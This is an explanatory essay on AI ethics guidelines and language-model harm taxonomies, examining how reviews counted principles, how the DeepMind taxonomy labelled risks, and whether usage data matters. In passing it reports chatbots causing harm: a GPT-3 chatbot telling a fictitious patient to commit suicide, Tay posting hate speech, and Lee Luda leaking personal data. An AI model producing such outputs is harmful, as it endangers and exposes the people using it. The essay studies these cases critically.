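# AI ethics principles and language model harm taxonomies: what they cover and how far they rest on real use

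## What principles, harm taxonomies and usage data are

AI ethics principles are general values, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, that an organisation asks people to respect when they develop or use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have published many such principles, mostly in non-binding documents called ethics guidelines. A harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm, or risk of harm, that a technology may cause. Since 2021, researchers have drawn up such lists for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Usage data is evidence of what people do with a system after its release. It can be logs of their conversations, summaries of those logs, or surveys of users.

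Critics say most of the principles and taxonomies were written without usage data. Whether that is a serious fault depends on what each kind of document is for and what other evidence its writers had.

### Guidelines and taxonomies

An ethics guideline is an organisation's statement of what people ought to do. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, class these documents as soft law, meaning that nobody can enforce them but they may persuade people, and so influence decisions in practice much as binding rules do. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the content of a large collection of guidelines into eleven principles. One of these, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm), comes close to the subject matter of a harm taxonomy. Some of the guidelines under that heading name particular dangers, such as malicious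 hacking. Others contain only a general call for safety, or a statement that AI should never cause foreseeable harm, and a developer cannot learn from these which harms to look for.

A harm taxonomy lists what may go wrong and groups the entries by type. It does not set out what anyone must do about them, though the people who compile it generally hope that developers will act on it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use.

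Harm categories can be top-down or bottom-up. Top-down categories come from theory, literature or experts, as in the DeepMind list. Bottom-up categories come from reading and sorting collected cases until groups emerge. Unlike a top-down list, which can include harms that nobody has suffered yet, a bottom-up list can include only what appears in the cases.

### A chatbot that gives medical advice

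For the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues invented an exchange in which a user tells a chatbot about a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and the chatbot attributes them all to a hangover. These are symptoms of an aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened blood vessel, and the user needs an ambulance.

In this example, the model's capability is producing a fluent answer to a medical question, whether or not the answer is right. A risk is a harm that may happen. Here, the risk is that a person with an aneurysm may believe the answer, go back to bed and end up worse off. A harm is a setback that has happened to someone, so there is no harm until a particular person has stayed at home and ended up worse off. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people write about AI on the discussion site Reddit, makes the same distinction between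 risk and harm. It also argues that fear of AI can itself be a significant setback for the person who feels it, even if nothing material follows.

Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model which is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one which is right half the time, because people will come to rely heavily on the better model and will suffer more when it fails. They qualified this claim with "arguably" and did not measure it. Because the claim is about how people behave, testing the model alone could not settle it.

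Risk also changes with the purpose of the conversation. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), which proposes assessing risks one application at a time, notes that a false statement may carry high risk if the user wants political information and low risk if the user wants fiction. A wrong dosage in the script of a hospital drama, for example, is unlikely to hurt anybody. Researchers call harms of this kind "sociotechnical" because a system produces them together with the people and institutions that use it.

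The 2021 report marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", but "observed" does not mean that anyone has come to harm. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the same work, defines an observed risk as one for which there is already evidence in language models. An anticipated risk is one that nobody has seen yet but that seems likely enough to deserve attention. The evidence for an observed risk can come from a test, so the label does not show that the researchers knew of harm in real use. For example, the report marks bad medical advice as observed because of a test in which a group of medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide. The chatbot answered that it thought so.

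### Six kinds of evidence

Someone compiling a framework could begin by asking experts about a risk such as bad medical advice. For the 2022 taxonomy, DeepMind researchers from several disciplines held what they called horizon-scanning workshops, where they discussed problems they had already met and those they expected. Experts can identify a danger before a product exists, but they cannot tell how often it will lead to harm, and colleagues at one company may well overlook the same things.

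Weidinger and colleagues followed their workshops with a review of political science, gender studies, safety research, civil society reports and news articles to find gaps in their list. Published literature adds what people outside the workshops have established or argued, but it cannot cover what has happened since they wrote. Rowe and colleagues note that research on AI harms tends to lag behind the technology, and that lists drawn from it may miss harms as the affected people would describe them.

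Laboratory tests measure how often a given model answers a given set of questions badly. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 patient questions to four chatbots, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and evaluated all 888 answers. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are out of date. The test also did not measure how many people ask such questions, whether they believe the replies, or what they do next. The study's warning that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice is plausible, but it depends on the 222 questions resembling what people ask in practice, which the test did not check.

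There is some reason to doubt such assumptions. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) points out that evaluations in formal medical settings leave out the vague, disorderly way people ask about their health day to day. It instead used cases collected from a crowd of participants. These participants were still posing as patients or medical professionals, so the cases were closer to ordinary use but did not come from it.

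An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. According to Rowe and colleagues, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, holds over 17,000 incidents that language models have picked out of the international news. The AI Incident Database, to which people submit reports from news, industry and academic sources, holds over 1,600. A well-documented incident can show that a real person was harmed, which a test on a fictitious patient cannot do. Incident reports can't show how common a harm is, because nobody files one about a conversation that went well, and a patient's death after bad advice may go unrecorded if no journalist hears of it.

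Users' accounts in surveys, interviews or posts can show what they did after a conversation and what it was like, but not the mistakes they failed to notice. This is a particular problem in medicine. *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024), a study of how people get health information, found that those with medical knowledge were more likely to discover a chatbot's "hallucinations", the false statements that a model makes up. The general public found the information sufficient to help them diagnose themselves. The people most exposed to bad advice may therefore be among the least likely to complain about it.

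Conversation logs record what users typed and what the system replied. A full set of logs lets an analyst estimate the prevalence of a harm, meaning the share of conversations or users affected, because it provides the total to divide by. But logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that the AI company Anthropic uses to find patterns across large numbers of conversations with Claude. They acknowledge that the tool cannot determine what a user really intended or follow what people go on to do. In the headache case, the log would contain the question and the bad answer, but not whether anyone called an ambulance. Logs also leave out people who never used the chatbot but were harmed by someone else's use of it.

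### The criticism

The *Clio* paper, which Anthropic published in December 2024, also contains the best-known version of the criticism. Tamkin and colleagues write that frameworks for AI ethics and governance "often lack empirical grounding in real-world usage patterns", which makes it difficult to fully capture or anticipate how AI systems affect society.

They name six works:

- the review of guidelines by Jobin and colleagues;
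- another review of guidelines, Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019);
- the DeepMind taxonomy in its 2021 version;
- the same taxonomy in its 2022 version;
- *Harms from increasingly agentic algorithmic systems* (2023), by Chan and colleagues;
- *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues.

They cite another paper by Weidinger and colleagues, *Sociotechnical safety evaluation of generative AI systems* (2023), for the claim about anticipation. The paper links harm to the setting in which people use a system.

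The passage makes two claims of unequal strength. The first, that frameworks lack grounding in usage, is about how people wrote them, and anyone can check it by reading the writers' accounts of their methods. The second, that harms are hard to anticipate without usage data, is about the limits of foresight, and supporting it requires cases in which usage data revealed harms that people had failed to foresee. Tamkin and colleagues hedge both claims ("often", "difficult", "fully") and present their own approach as a complement to theoretical work. Their paper introduces their company's tool for analysing the usage data it holds, which gives them an interest in the matter but is no reason to think them wrong.

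It is a little odd, though, to make the same complaint about all six works. Jobin and Hagendorff reviewed guidelines written by others. Their evidence was the text of those guidelines, and chatbot logs would not have helped them count how many mention privacy. Principles also don't predict how people will use chatbots. Even if hardly anyone asked chatbots about their health, developers would still have a duty not to harm the few who did. Usage data could change how a developer applies a principle and where the developer looks first for harm.

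Taxonomies are more open to this criticism, because a list of possible harms can be wrong about which harms occur. But Weidinger and colleagues wrote theirs between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the public had had little chance to use such systems. They conceded part of the criticism in advance, calling their list a snapshot and a starting point and saying it probably missed risks that only time would reveal. They also left out risks that depend on specific applications; the 2022 version gives chatbots for psychotherapy as an example.

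A framework that "lacks grounding" might be incomplete, misjudge the ranking or size of harms, or have no effect on what anyone does. It can have any of these faults without the others, and each takes different evidence to detect.

The medical example counts in favour of the taxonomy's completeness, since the 2021 list included bad medical advice. Usage data, incident reports and users' accounts can all reveal a harm missing from a list. One clear case is enough to prove a gap, but probably no amount of data could prove that a list is complete.

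Ranking harms and estimating their size are harder, because they require rates and a judgement of severity, and the label "observed" is not a rate. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. A harm that affected one in 100,000 of them each week would reach 12,000 people, while one that affected one in a hundred would reach 12 million, yet each could take up a single line in a taxonomy. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* makes a related objection from the developer's perspective, arguing that taxonomies are invaluable for mapping the range of harms but too broad for judging the risks of a particular application.

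Hagendorff asked whether guidelines actually affect decisions in AI and replied, "No, most often not." In his view, ethics lacks the means to enforce its own demands. Ienca and Vayena were more hopeful a year later. They called soft law a useful tool for influencing public decisions about AI, but warned that it is no substitute for binding rules and that companies may promote self-regulation to avoid them. Jobin and colleagues had already found it unclear which principles should take priority, who should enforce them and how researchers could comply. Conversation logs would do little to settle this disagreement, because they do not show what a developer decided and why, which one would need to know to tell whether a guideline changed a product.

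## What the reviews of AI ethics guidelines found

By 2019, organisations had published so many AI ethics guidelines that researchers started to collect and compare them, mainly to find out whether the writers agreed. These reviews are good evidence of which values the guidelines mention and who issued them. They are weaker evidence of agreement, because how much agreement reviewers find depends heavily on how broadly they define each principle. The reviews also cannot show what developers do after reading a guideline, which has been studied much less.

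### How 84 documents became eleven principles

No complete database of guidelines existed, so Jobin and colleagues built their own collection. They found 27 documents through four web pages that listed links to guidelines, after removing duplicates and documents that did not qualify. They then ran six Google searches, for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked the first 200 results of each, which added 28. The references in the documents they already had led to another 17. They continued to look for new guidelines until 23 April 2019 and found 12 more, for a total of 84. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related subject in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

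One researcher then read the documents and attached a code, a short label such as "explainability" or "redress", to every relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into themes using the philosophical literature on ethics, then merged some of the themes, leaving eleven principles. The principles therefore came partly from that literature and not only from the documents.

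| Principle | Different codes under the heading | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 16 | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | 9 | 60 |
| Responsibility | 4 | 60 |
| Privacy | 2 | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 6 | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 7 | 34 |
| Trust | 1 | 28 |
| Sustainability | 4 | 14 |
| Dignity | 1 | 13 |
| Solidarity | 3 | 6 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues described this as a global convergence, though they also said the guidelines differ substantially in how they interpret the principles, why they consider them important, whom they apply them to and how they would implement them.

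The documents that converged came from a limited range of countries. The United States accounted for 20 and the United Kingdom for 14, together more than a third of the collection. No African or South American country was represented except through international organisations. Private companies issued 19 of the documents, government agencies 18, and universities and research institutes 9.

Part of that absence probably comes from how the reviews searched. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a review by a team based mostly in Brazil, covered documents in Portuguese and Spanish as well as English, French and German. The team gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, including seven from Latin America, three of them from Brazil, but found only one from Africa. They warn against concluding that Africans were not discussing the subject, because 17 of the African Union's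 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, and Mauritius had published a national AI strategy. A reviewer who looks only for guidelines will miss debate in statutes and academic papers.

### Agreement and the breadth of the headings

The heading "justice and fairness" covers sixteen codes, including bias, equality, diversity, accessibility, redress, and the distribution of AI's benefits. Suppose one organisation's guideline asks engineers to check their training data for bias, and another's demands that anyone refused a loan by an algorithm be able to appeal to a human. Each guideline adds one to the total of 68. But a company could follow the first without letting anybody appeal, so the total does not show that the two organisations want the same thing.

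Jobin and colleagues also found considerable disagreement among the guidelines under this heading. Companies mentioned discrimination significantly less often than fairness or unwanted bias, and public bodies paid particular attention to the labour market. Some guidelines proposed technical standards, while others proposed audits, stronger legal rights or a more diverse workforce. Proposals for transparency also differed. Private companies mostly suggested technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly suggested audits. Citing the 68 as a measure of consensus leaves out these disagreements.

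Principles with more codes were also easier for a document to match, so justice, with sixteen codes, had an advantage in the ranking over dignity, with one. The number of codes can't explain the whole ranking, since privacy had only two and was still found in 47 documents.

Guy, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, criticise the breadth of the justice heading, and their results give a rough idea of its effect. They analysed 80 documents from organisations that shape AI policy in the United Kingdom and counted several of the heading's component ideas separately. Fairness appeared in 64% of the documents, bias or discrimination in 55%, inclusion or diversity in 46% and accessibility in 26%. In the earlier review, the combined heading appeared in 81%. The two collections contain different documents from different years, so the grouping may not explain the whole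 gap. The figure for fairness still shows some agreement, at least on the use of the word.

But splitting principles into narrow categories can create apparent disagreement, just as grouping them can create apparent agreement. Guy and colleagues used 31 categories, some of which, such as "risk", "stakeholders" and "effective", are hardly principles. With so many narrow categories, none was likely to appear in every document, and the most common, transparency, appeared in 76%. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted 36 documents into only eight themes and, according to Corrêa and colleagues, found fairness and non-discrimination in every document. The reviews cannot settle whether the field is "converging" or "fragmented", because either finding depends partly on the categories the reviewer chose.

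The coding is also somewhat noisy. When a third person recoded 13 of the documents in the British collection, their coding matched the original 73% of the time. Guy and colleagues consider this a good score given the number of categories. It seems too low to support much confidence in small differences, because each decision was a yes or a no, and two coders who were guessing would often agree by chance.

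### What larger and later collections added

In their report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents and found transparency in 101 of them, or 87%, the same share as in the earlier, smaller review. Justice rose from 81% to 84%, and solidarity, again the least common principle, from 7% to 9%. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Ienca and Vayena had also worked on the earlier one, used its list of documents as one of their starting points, and sorted what they found into its eleven headings. Their results show that the pattern held as the collection grew, but not that a different team with different headings would have found it.

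They also compared regions, using a program that searched each document for words associated with each principle. A single match was enough to record the principle as present. One of the codes under justice is "challenge", for people's right to challenge a decision, but a program that searched for the bare word would also count a document that called climate change a challenge. The reported regional differences, such as a stronger emphasis on solidarity within the Council of Europe's member countries, are therefore best read as differences in vocabulary.

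Schiff and colleagues compared guidelines from different types of organisation in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021). They examined 112 documents from 25 countries and recorded how many of 25 topics each one covered and in what depth. Documents from governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies, engaged more with law, and had more people involved in drafting them. Measuring breadth is more informative than another count of principles, because two guidelines can both mention privacy and fairness while one omits most other subjects.

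Guy and colleagues found large differences of this kind. Inclusion or diversity appeared in 15 of the 16 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies, but in only 2 of the 15 from universities. All six documents from the legal sector mentioned lawfulness, compared with 3 of the 16 from technology companies. Some of these groups are very small, and Guy and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance.

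Whether companies or governments appear to mention human rights more often can depend on which documents a review collects. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 200-document review, reports that 88% of the private-sector documents in Fjeld and colleagues' collection referred to human rights, compared with 46% of the government ones. In the British collection, 14 of the 16 governmental and intergovernmental documents mentioned human rights, compared with 5 of the 16 from technology companies. But the governmental group includes bodies such as the United Nations, which would be expected to mention them. Neither result shows whether companies or governments in general care more about human rights.

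The reviews also show that guidelines changed over time, which bears on the criticism that their writers ignored real use. Corrêa and colleagues report that transparency was not among the ten most common principles in documents from 2014, but was the dominant concern by 2018, the year 61 of their 200 documents came out. They suggest that well-publicised cases may have drawn attention to the field. In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was almost twice as likely to wrongly label a black defendant high-risk as a white one. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and news broke that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent for political advertising. Corrêa and colleagues did not trace any guideline to these events. If they are right, though, the writers did respond to evidence of how people were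 using AI, but that evidence came from cases that reached the newspapers, which are a poor guide to what is common.

Of the 80 documents in the British collection, 62 date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Guy and colleagues found that these documents mention lawfulness, misuse, accuracy and effectiveness more often than the 18 earlier ones, and safety, reliability and responsibility less often. This change may have come from new kinds of organisations publishing principles, rather than from existing ones revising theirs in response to chatbots. All of the documents from universities, law firms, the media and health organisations came out after the launch, while technology companies and governments published both before and after it.

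Some of the newer guidelines were written in response to a particular use. Thirteen of the fifteen university documents addressed only the university's own members, and eight mentioned accuracy, an obvious concern for an institution whose students have started to write with chatbots. Their writers could observe this use around them more directly than someone drafting principles for all of AI in 2018 could. The review does not establish whether the writers examined evidence of how students used the tools.

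### What Hagendorff found missing

Hagendorff chose a small set of guidelines that he considered influential in the international debate and examined which issues they covered. His preprint covers 21 guidelines, while the version published in 2020 covers 22, as Guy and colleagues note, so sources give different figures for what is essentially one study. The numbers here come from the preprint.

He counted an issue only if the guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, so a single keyword was not enough. He made an exception for documents so short that they consisted entirely of brief mentions. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines, and transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 15. The future of employment appeared in 8, diversity among the people who develop AI in 6, and the protection of whistleblowers in 2.

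Hagendorff found it striking that the most common issues were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes. A company can measure whether a program rejects more women than men and can buy or download software that reduces the difference, but no software solves the loss of social cohesion. Corrêa and colleagues similarly suggest in their preprint that transparency may be popular because people prefer to express concern about problems they have some idea how to solve.

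This explanation is plausible, but the table only partly supports it. Explainability, on which computer scientists have done a great deal of technical work, appeared in 10 guidelines, fewer than the common good, for which nobody has a technical fix. Laws also covered privacy and discrimination long before the current interest in AI, so writers may have started with issues their lawyers already knew. Hagendorff did not try to separate these explanations. He also proposed that the emphasis on calculable values reflects a "male" way of thinking about ethics, noting that women made up 37.1% of the named authors. Counting authors cannot establish that, although he pointed out that the reports of AI Now, a research institute led mainly by women, focused more than others on the social and ecological setting of AI.

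One of those reports, from 2018, was the only document in his sample that discussed the hidden costs of AI, by which he meant the energy and rare minerals the industry consumes, the electronic waste it leaves, and the poorly paid workers who label training data and moderate content. Several guidelines praised AI as a means to a sustainable society without considering whether producing it was sustainable. Usage data can't fill this gap, because a record of conversations with a chatbot contains nothing about the people who labelled its training data or the power station that supplied its electricity.

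The gap in coverage of sustainability may have narrowed since. Jobin and colleagues found the topic in 17% of their documents, and Guy and colleagues found it in 44% of theirs. But only 4 of the 80 documents in the British collection mentioned workforce displacement, and none of the governmental ones did.

Hagendorff also found that hardly any guideline discussed the political abuse of AI through automated propaganda or faked videos. Only the Montréal Declaration, a code of ethics from the Université de Montréal, addressed democratic control of AI systems, and no guideline discussed how much companies fund university research on AI.

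He also claimed that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human's. The part about existential threats is wrong. His sample included the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in 2017. One principle explicitly covers catastrophic and existential risks and requires efforts to plan for them and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. Another requires strict safety and control measures for systems that can improve or copy themselves. The whole document is only 646 words long by Hagendorff's count, so even these brief statements should have qualified as discussion under his rule for short documents.

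It would be more defensible to say that guidelines neglected the subject. Corrêa and colleagues judged that about 2% of their 200 documents were mainly about long-term problems, such as existential risk. Another 52% combined short-term and long-term concerns, but that category also included autonomous weapons and job losses, so it does not show how many documents mentioned human extinction. Hagendorff attributed the supposed silence to real experts generally regarding strong AI as a rather absurd idea, a claim few people in the field would make today.

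### Whether guidelines change behaviour

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the experiment that critics of guidelines cite most often. It tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, and did not concern AI in particular. As Hagendorff describes it, the researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios that called for an ethical decision, on subjects including the collection of users' data, intellectual property, code quality and honesty towards a customer. Only some participants saw the ACM code. Their answers showed no statistically significant difference from those of the other participants in any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

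Hagendorff took this to mean that the effectiveness of ethical codes is almost zero. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 academic studies, states that the code has no impact on ethical decisions. Both claims go further than the result supports, because a study of 168 people can miss a small effect. The participants also answered questions about imaginary cases after, at most, looking at a document, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an employer trains its staff in a code over several years or dismisses people who break it. It is reasonable evidence against the idea that giving developers a list of principles will change their decisions, which seems to be most of what many organisations hoped for.

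The conditions under which developers work give better reasons for doubt. Hagendorff argued that companies do not systematically teach engineers ethics or give them the power to raise concerns, and that many businesses put speed above everything else. The most common obstacles in the studies Khan and colleagues reviewed were vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge. More usage data would not remove either obstacle, although examples from real use might make a vague principle easier to understand.

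Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why principles might work in medicine and fail in AI. Medical ethics also relies on a short list of general principles, including beneficence and non-maleficence. But doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a legal and professional duty. They have a long tradition of working out what good practice requires, and a doctor who ignores it can lose the right to practise. AI developers have no equivalent common aim, since their employers' interests may conflict with those of users. They also lack proven methods for turning principles into design decisions, and in most cases nobody can bar them from practising. On this account, the agreement that reviewers found among guidelines could be misleading, because it hides disputes that will emerge only when people apply the principles.

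In healthcare, published discussion of AI ethics appears to take place mostly before anyone can observe how doctors and patients use a system. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of 673 studies, identified 44 that developed a particular clinical application and rated each on a scale of technological readiness. Thirty-one were at level 4 or below, which means early development, and twelve had reached the stage of validating a model. One tested its model in real time, though outside the normal clinical workflow. The reviewers found no study that discussed ethical principles for a system at level 7 or above, where a prototype operates in its intended setting. Manufacturers may still discuss ethics privately once they have a product.

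Guidelines could still have an effect by supplying tools, but it is unclear how many do. The published version of the 200-document review reports that 2% of the documents contain practical means of implementing their principles, while the preprint gives 27% for the same number of documents. A dropped digit seems the most likely explanation, but in the published version Corrêa and colleagues also describe the field as having a significant lack of practical implementations, so the 2% figure needs a caveat.

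Hagendorff thought the datasheets proposed by Gebru and colleagues could work. They proposed that every training dataset come with a standard document stating why and how the data was collected, what it contains and which purposes it suits. An engineer can fill in a datasheet or notice that one is missing, which is harder to do with a commitment to justice.

Guidelines could also influence companies through legislation. In the preprint, Corrêa and colleagues summarise a defence of principles by Seger (2022), who argues that they are a valuable starting point for discussing regulation and can bring a society's cultural context into new rules. The number of AI-related bills passed into law in the countries they cite rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. If principles influenced those laws, they may have changed what companies do without changing any engineer's mind, and an experiment like the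 one on the ACM code would not detect that effect. But the rise does not show that guidelines caused the laws, since the scandals that prompted the guidelines could also have prompted the legislation.

### Do norms need usage data?

Whether guidelines influence what people build is a separate question from whether their writers needed evidence of how people use AI. A defender of the guidelines could reply to Tamkin and colleagues that, because principles are norms rather than forecasts, usage data can help people decide how to apply and prioritize them but cannot show whether they are right.

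What a principle requires in practice depends on how people use the system. A duty to protect personal information requires much more of a chatbot if people tell it about their illnesses and marriages than if they use it only to convert units, so the developer needs some evidence of use to know how much the duty requires.

Facts also matter when principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of larger and more diverse datasets, which could make a system less biased but would be in tension with people's right to control their own data. To choose between these, a developer would want to know how much bias the additional data would remove and how many people would object to supplying it. The answers would show what would be lost with each option, but someone would still have to decide how much privacy a given reduction in bias is worth.

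The reply is strongest for principles that people value for their own sake, such as dignity. It is less convincing for transparency, the most common principle in most of these reviews. Jobin and colleagues mention an argument that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself but a condition that can help or hinder other principles. If so, its value depends on what happens when companies disclose things. An explanation may do no good if users do not read it or if it persuades them to rely on a bad answer, and finding out how often that happens requires evidence about users. The reply is also less convincing for trust. Many guidelines aim to increase public trust in AI, while at least one warns against excessive trust. Which advice is better depends on how reliable a system is and how much its users already rely on it.

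The reply also leaves open how writers choose which norms to include. A guideline can't list everything a developer ought not to do, so its writers include what they think is likely or serious enough to mention, and that involves a forecast. Truthfulness was among the least common principles in the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, most of them from 2017 to 2019. They note that it became newly urgent as generative AI spread. Guy and colleagues report that "hallucinations" were among the five most discussed topics in Hagendorff's 2024 review of 179 documents on the ethics of generative AI, which included academic papers. Misleading people was as wrong in 2018 as in 2024, but few of the earlier writers had expected a machine that would do it so fluently.

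## Two harm taxonomies built from workshops and literature

Forecasting is the whole purpose of a harm taxonomy but only part of writing a guideline, so it is fair to ask what evidence a taxonomy is based on. The DeepMind taxonomy and a second one, by a team mostly from Google, are based on published research and their compilers' own judgement. Some of that research studied people using AI systems, but little of it studied people using language models.

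### How the DeepMind researchers made their list

Weidinger and colleagues describe their aim as responsible innovation, in which a technology's developers try to foresee its effects and act on what they find. In the 2022 version, they describe holding workshops before reviewing the literature, but in the 2021 report they describe first collecting risks from research and news reports, then adding others from their own experience. An outsider could not repeat the process, because they do not report in the 2022 version how many workshops they held or which risks they considered and dropped. All 23 authors had positions at DeepMind, and three of them also had university posts.

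The list covers only risks from running a language model. It leaves out harms from building one, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data. It also excludes superintelligence, capabilities several years away, and models that combine text with images or robotics.

For each risk, the 2021 report describes the problem and gives examples from research. In the first five areas it adds a short exchange between a user and a model, nearly always an invented one. Some of the labels and entries changed in the 2022 version:

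| Area | Risk | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Observed |
| | Norms that exclude some people | Observed | Observed |
| | Toxic language | Observed | Observed |
| | Lower performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Observed |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | Observed |
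| | Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Leaking or inferring other sensitive information | Anticipated | Merged with the two above |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Observed | Observed |
| | Material harm from bad information, e.g. in medicine or law | Observed | Observed |
| | Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Observed | Merged with the one above |
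| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Observed |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on systems that seem human | Anticipated | Anticipated |
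| | Exploiting users' trust, nudging or manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated, as two risks |
| | Stereotypes in an assistant's apparent gender or ethnicity | Observed | Observed |
| Automation, access and environment | Environmental harm from running models | Observed | Observed |
| | Greater inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Damage to creative work as a living | Anticipated | Anticipated |
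| | Unequal access to the benefits | Observed | Anticipated |

The 2021 report therefore has eleven observed risks and ten anticipated ones. The 2022 version still gives the total as 21, but after the two mergers and the split, its headings list only 20, ten observed and ten anticipated.

The first area covers prejudice and abuse in a model's output, which come mostly from its training text. It also covers models that work badly for some groups. For example, more than 80 million people speak Javanese, but Weidinger and colleagues found no systematic effort to create labelled training data in the language.

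An information hazard is a true statement that does harm, such as somebody's phone number or a company's trade secret. Misinformation harms come from false statements. According to the 2021 report, models would keep producing false statements because training teaches them which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence can be false. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if both training sentences were true.

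Malicious uses require someone who intends harm. Interaction harms arise in conversation with a system, because people may trust it too much or confide in it. The last area covers effects on society at large, which Weidinger and colleagues considered hard to forecast because they depend on economic and social conditions as well as the model.

The 2021 labels class eight of the ten risks in the first three areas as observed, but only three of the eleven in the last three. Researchers can find many of the problems in the first three areas by reading a model's output, while the harm in the last three usually depends on what people do with that output. One would expect this pattern from researchers who could test models but had little chance to watch the public use them.

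### What counted as an observation

The introduction to the 2021 report describes anticipated risks as those that need further work to show "real-world manifestations". This makes the observed risks sound better established than they were, because most of them, including bad medical advice, had appeared in tests rather than in real use.

When researchers tested GPT-3 on analogies, for instance, it linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. Other researchers generated text with GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples repeated training text word for word, sometimes including personal details. DeepMind's researchers found it "straightforward" to make their own language model, Gopher, produce toxic or harmful statements, but none of these tests involved an ordinary user.

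Some of the taxonomy's examples did come from products that people were using. Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company ScatterLab, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after it posted hate speech and denied the Holocaust. The 2022 version adds that Copilot, a programming assistant built on GPT-3, had leaked working API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service. Like other reported incidents, these cases do not show how common such leaks or hateful posts were.

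Test results are stronger evidence of harm for some risks than for others. If a researcher can extract a stranger's phone number from a model, the stranger's privacy has already been harmed, so usage data would add little. An insult produced in a test is much weaker evidence, because an insult has to reach someone to do harm. Bad medical advice is weaker evidence still, because a patient has to act on it.

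The taxonomy lists environmental harm from running language models as an "observed" risk, but Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that most of the available evidence concerned training them. They reasoned that running models might use more energy overall, because Amazon and Nvidia had estimated that it accounts for 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing. That inference is sensible, but the label "observed" somewhat overstates the evidence.

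The labels "observed" and "anticipated" were sometimes applied loosely. The 2021 report classed disinformation as an anticipated risk, even though it described a student's GPT-3 blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a technology news site, with few readers noticing that a machine had written it. In 2022 disinformation became an observed risk, and the same student was part of the evidence. Unequal access went from observed to anticipated without explanation. The labels were therefore a fairly unstable basis for deciding which risks to deal with first.

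### Applications outside the scope

Weidinger and colleagues excluded specific applications, such as psychotherapy chatbots, except for general conversational agents. The exclusion was probably made partly for practical reasons. They note in the 2021 report that affected communities are hard to identify early in a model's development, before anyone has defined a product or its users.

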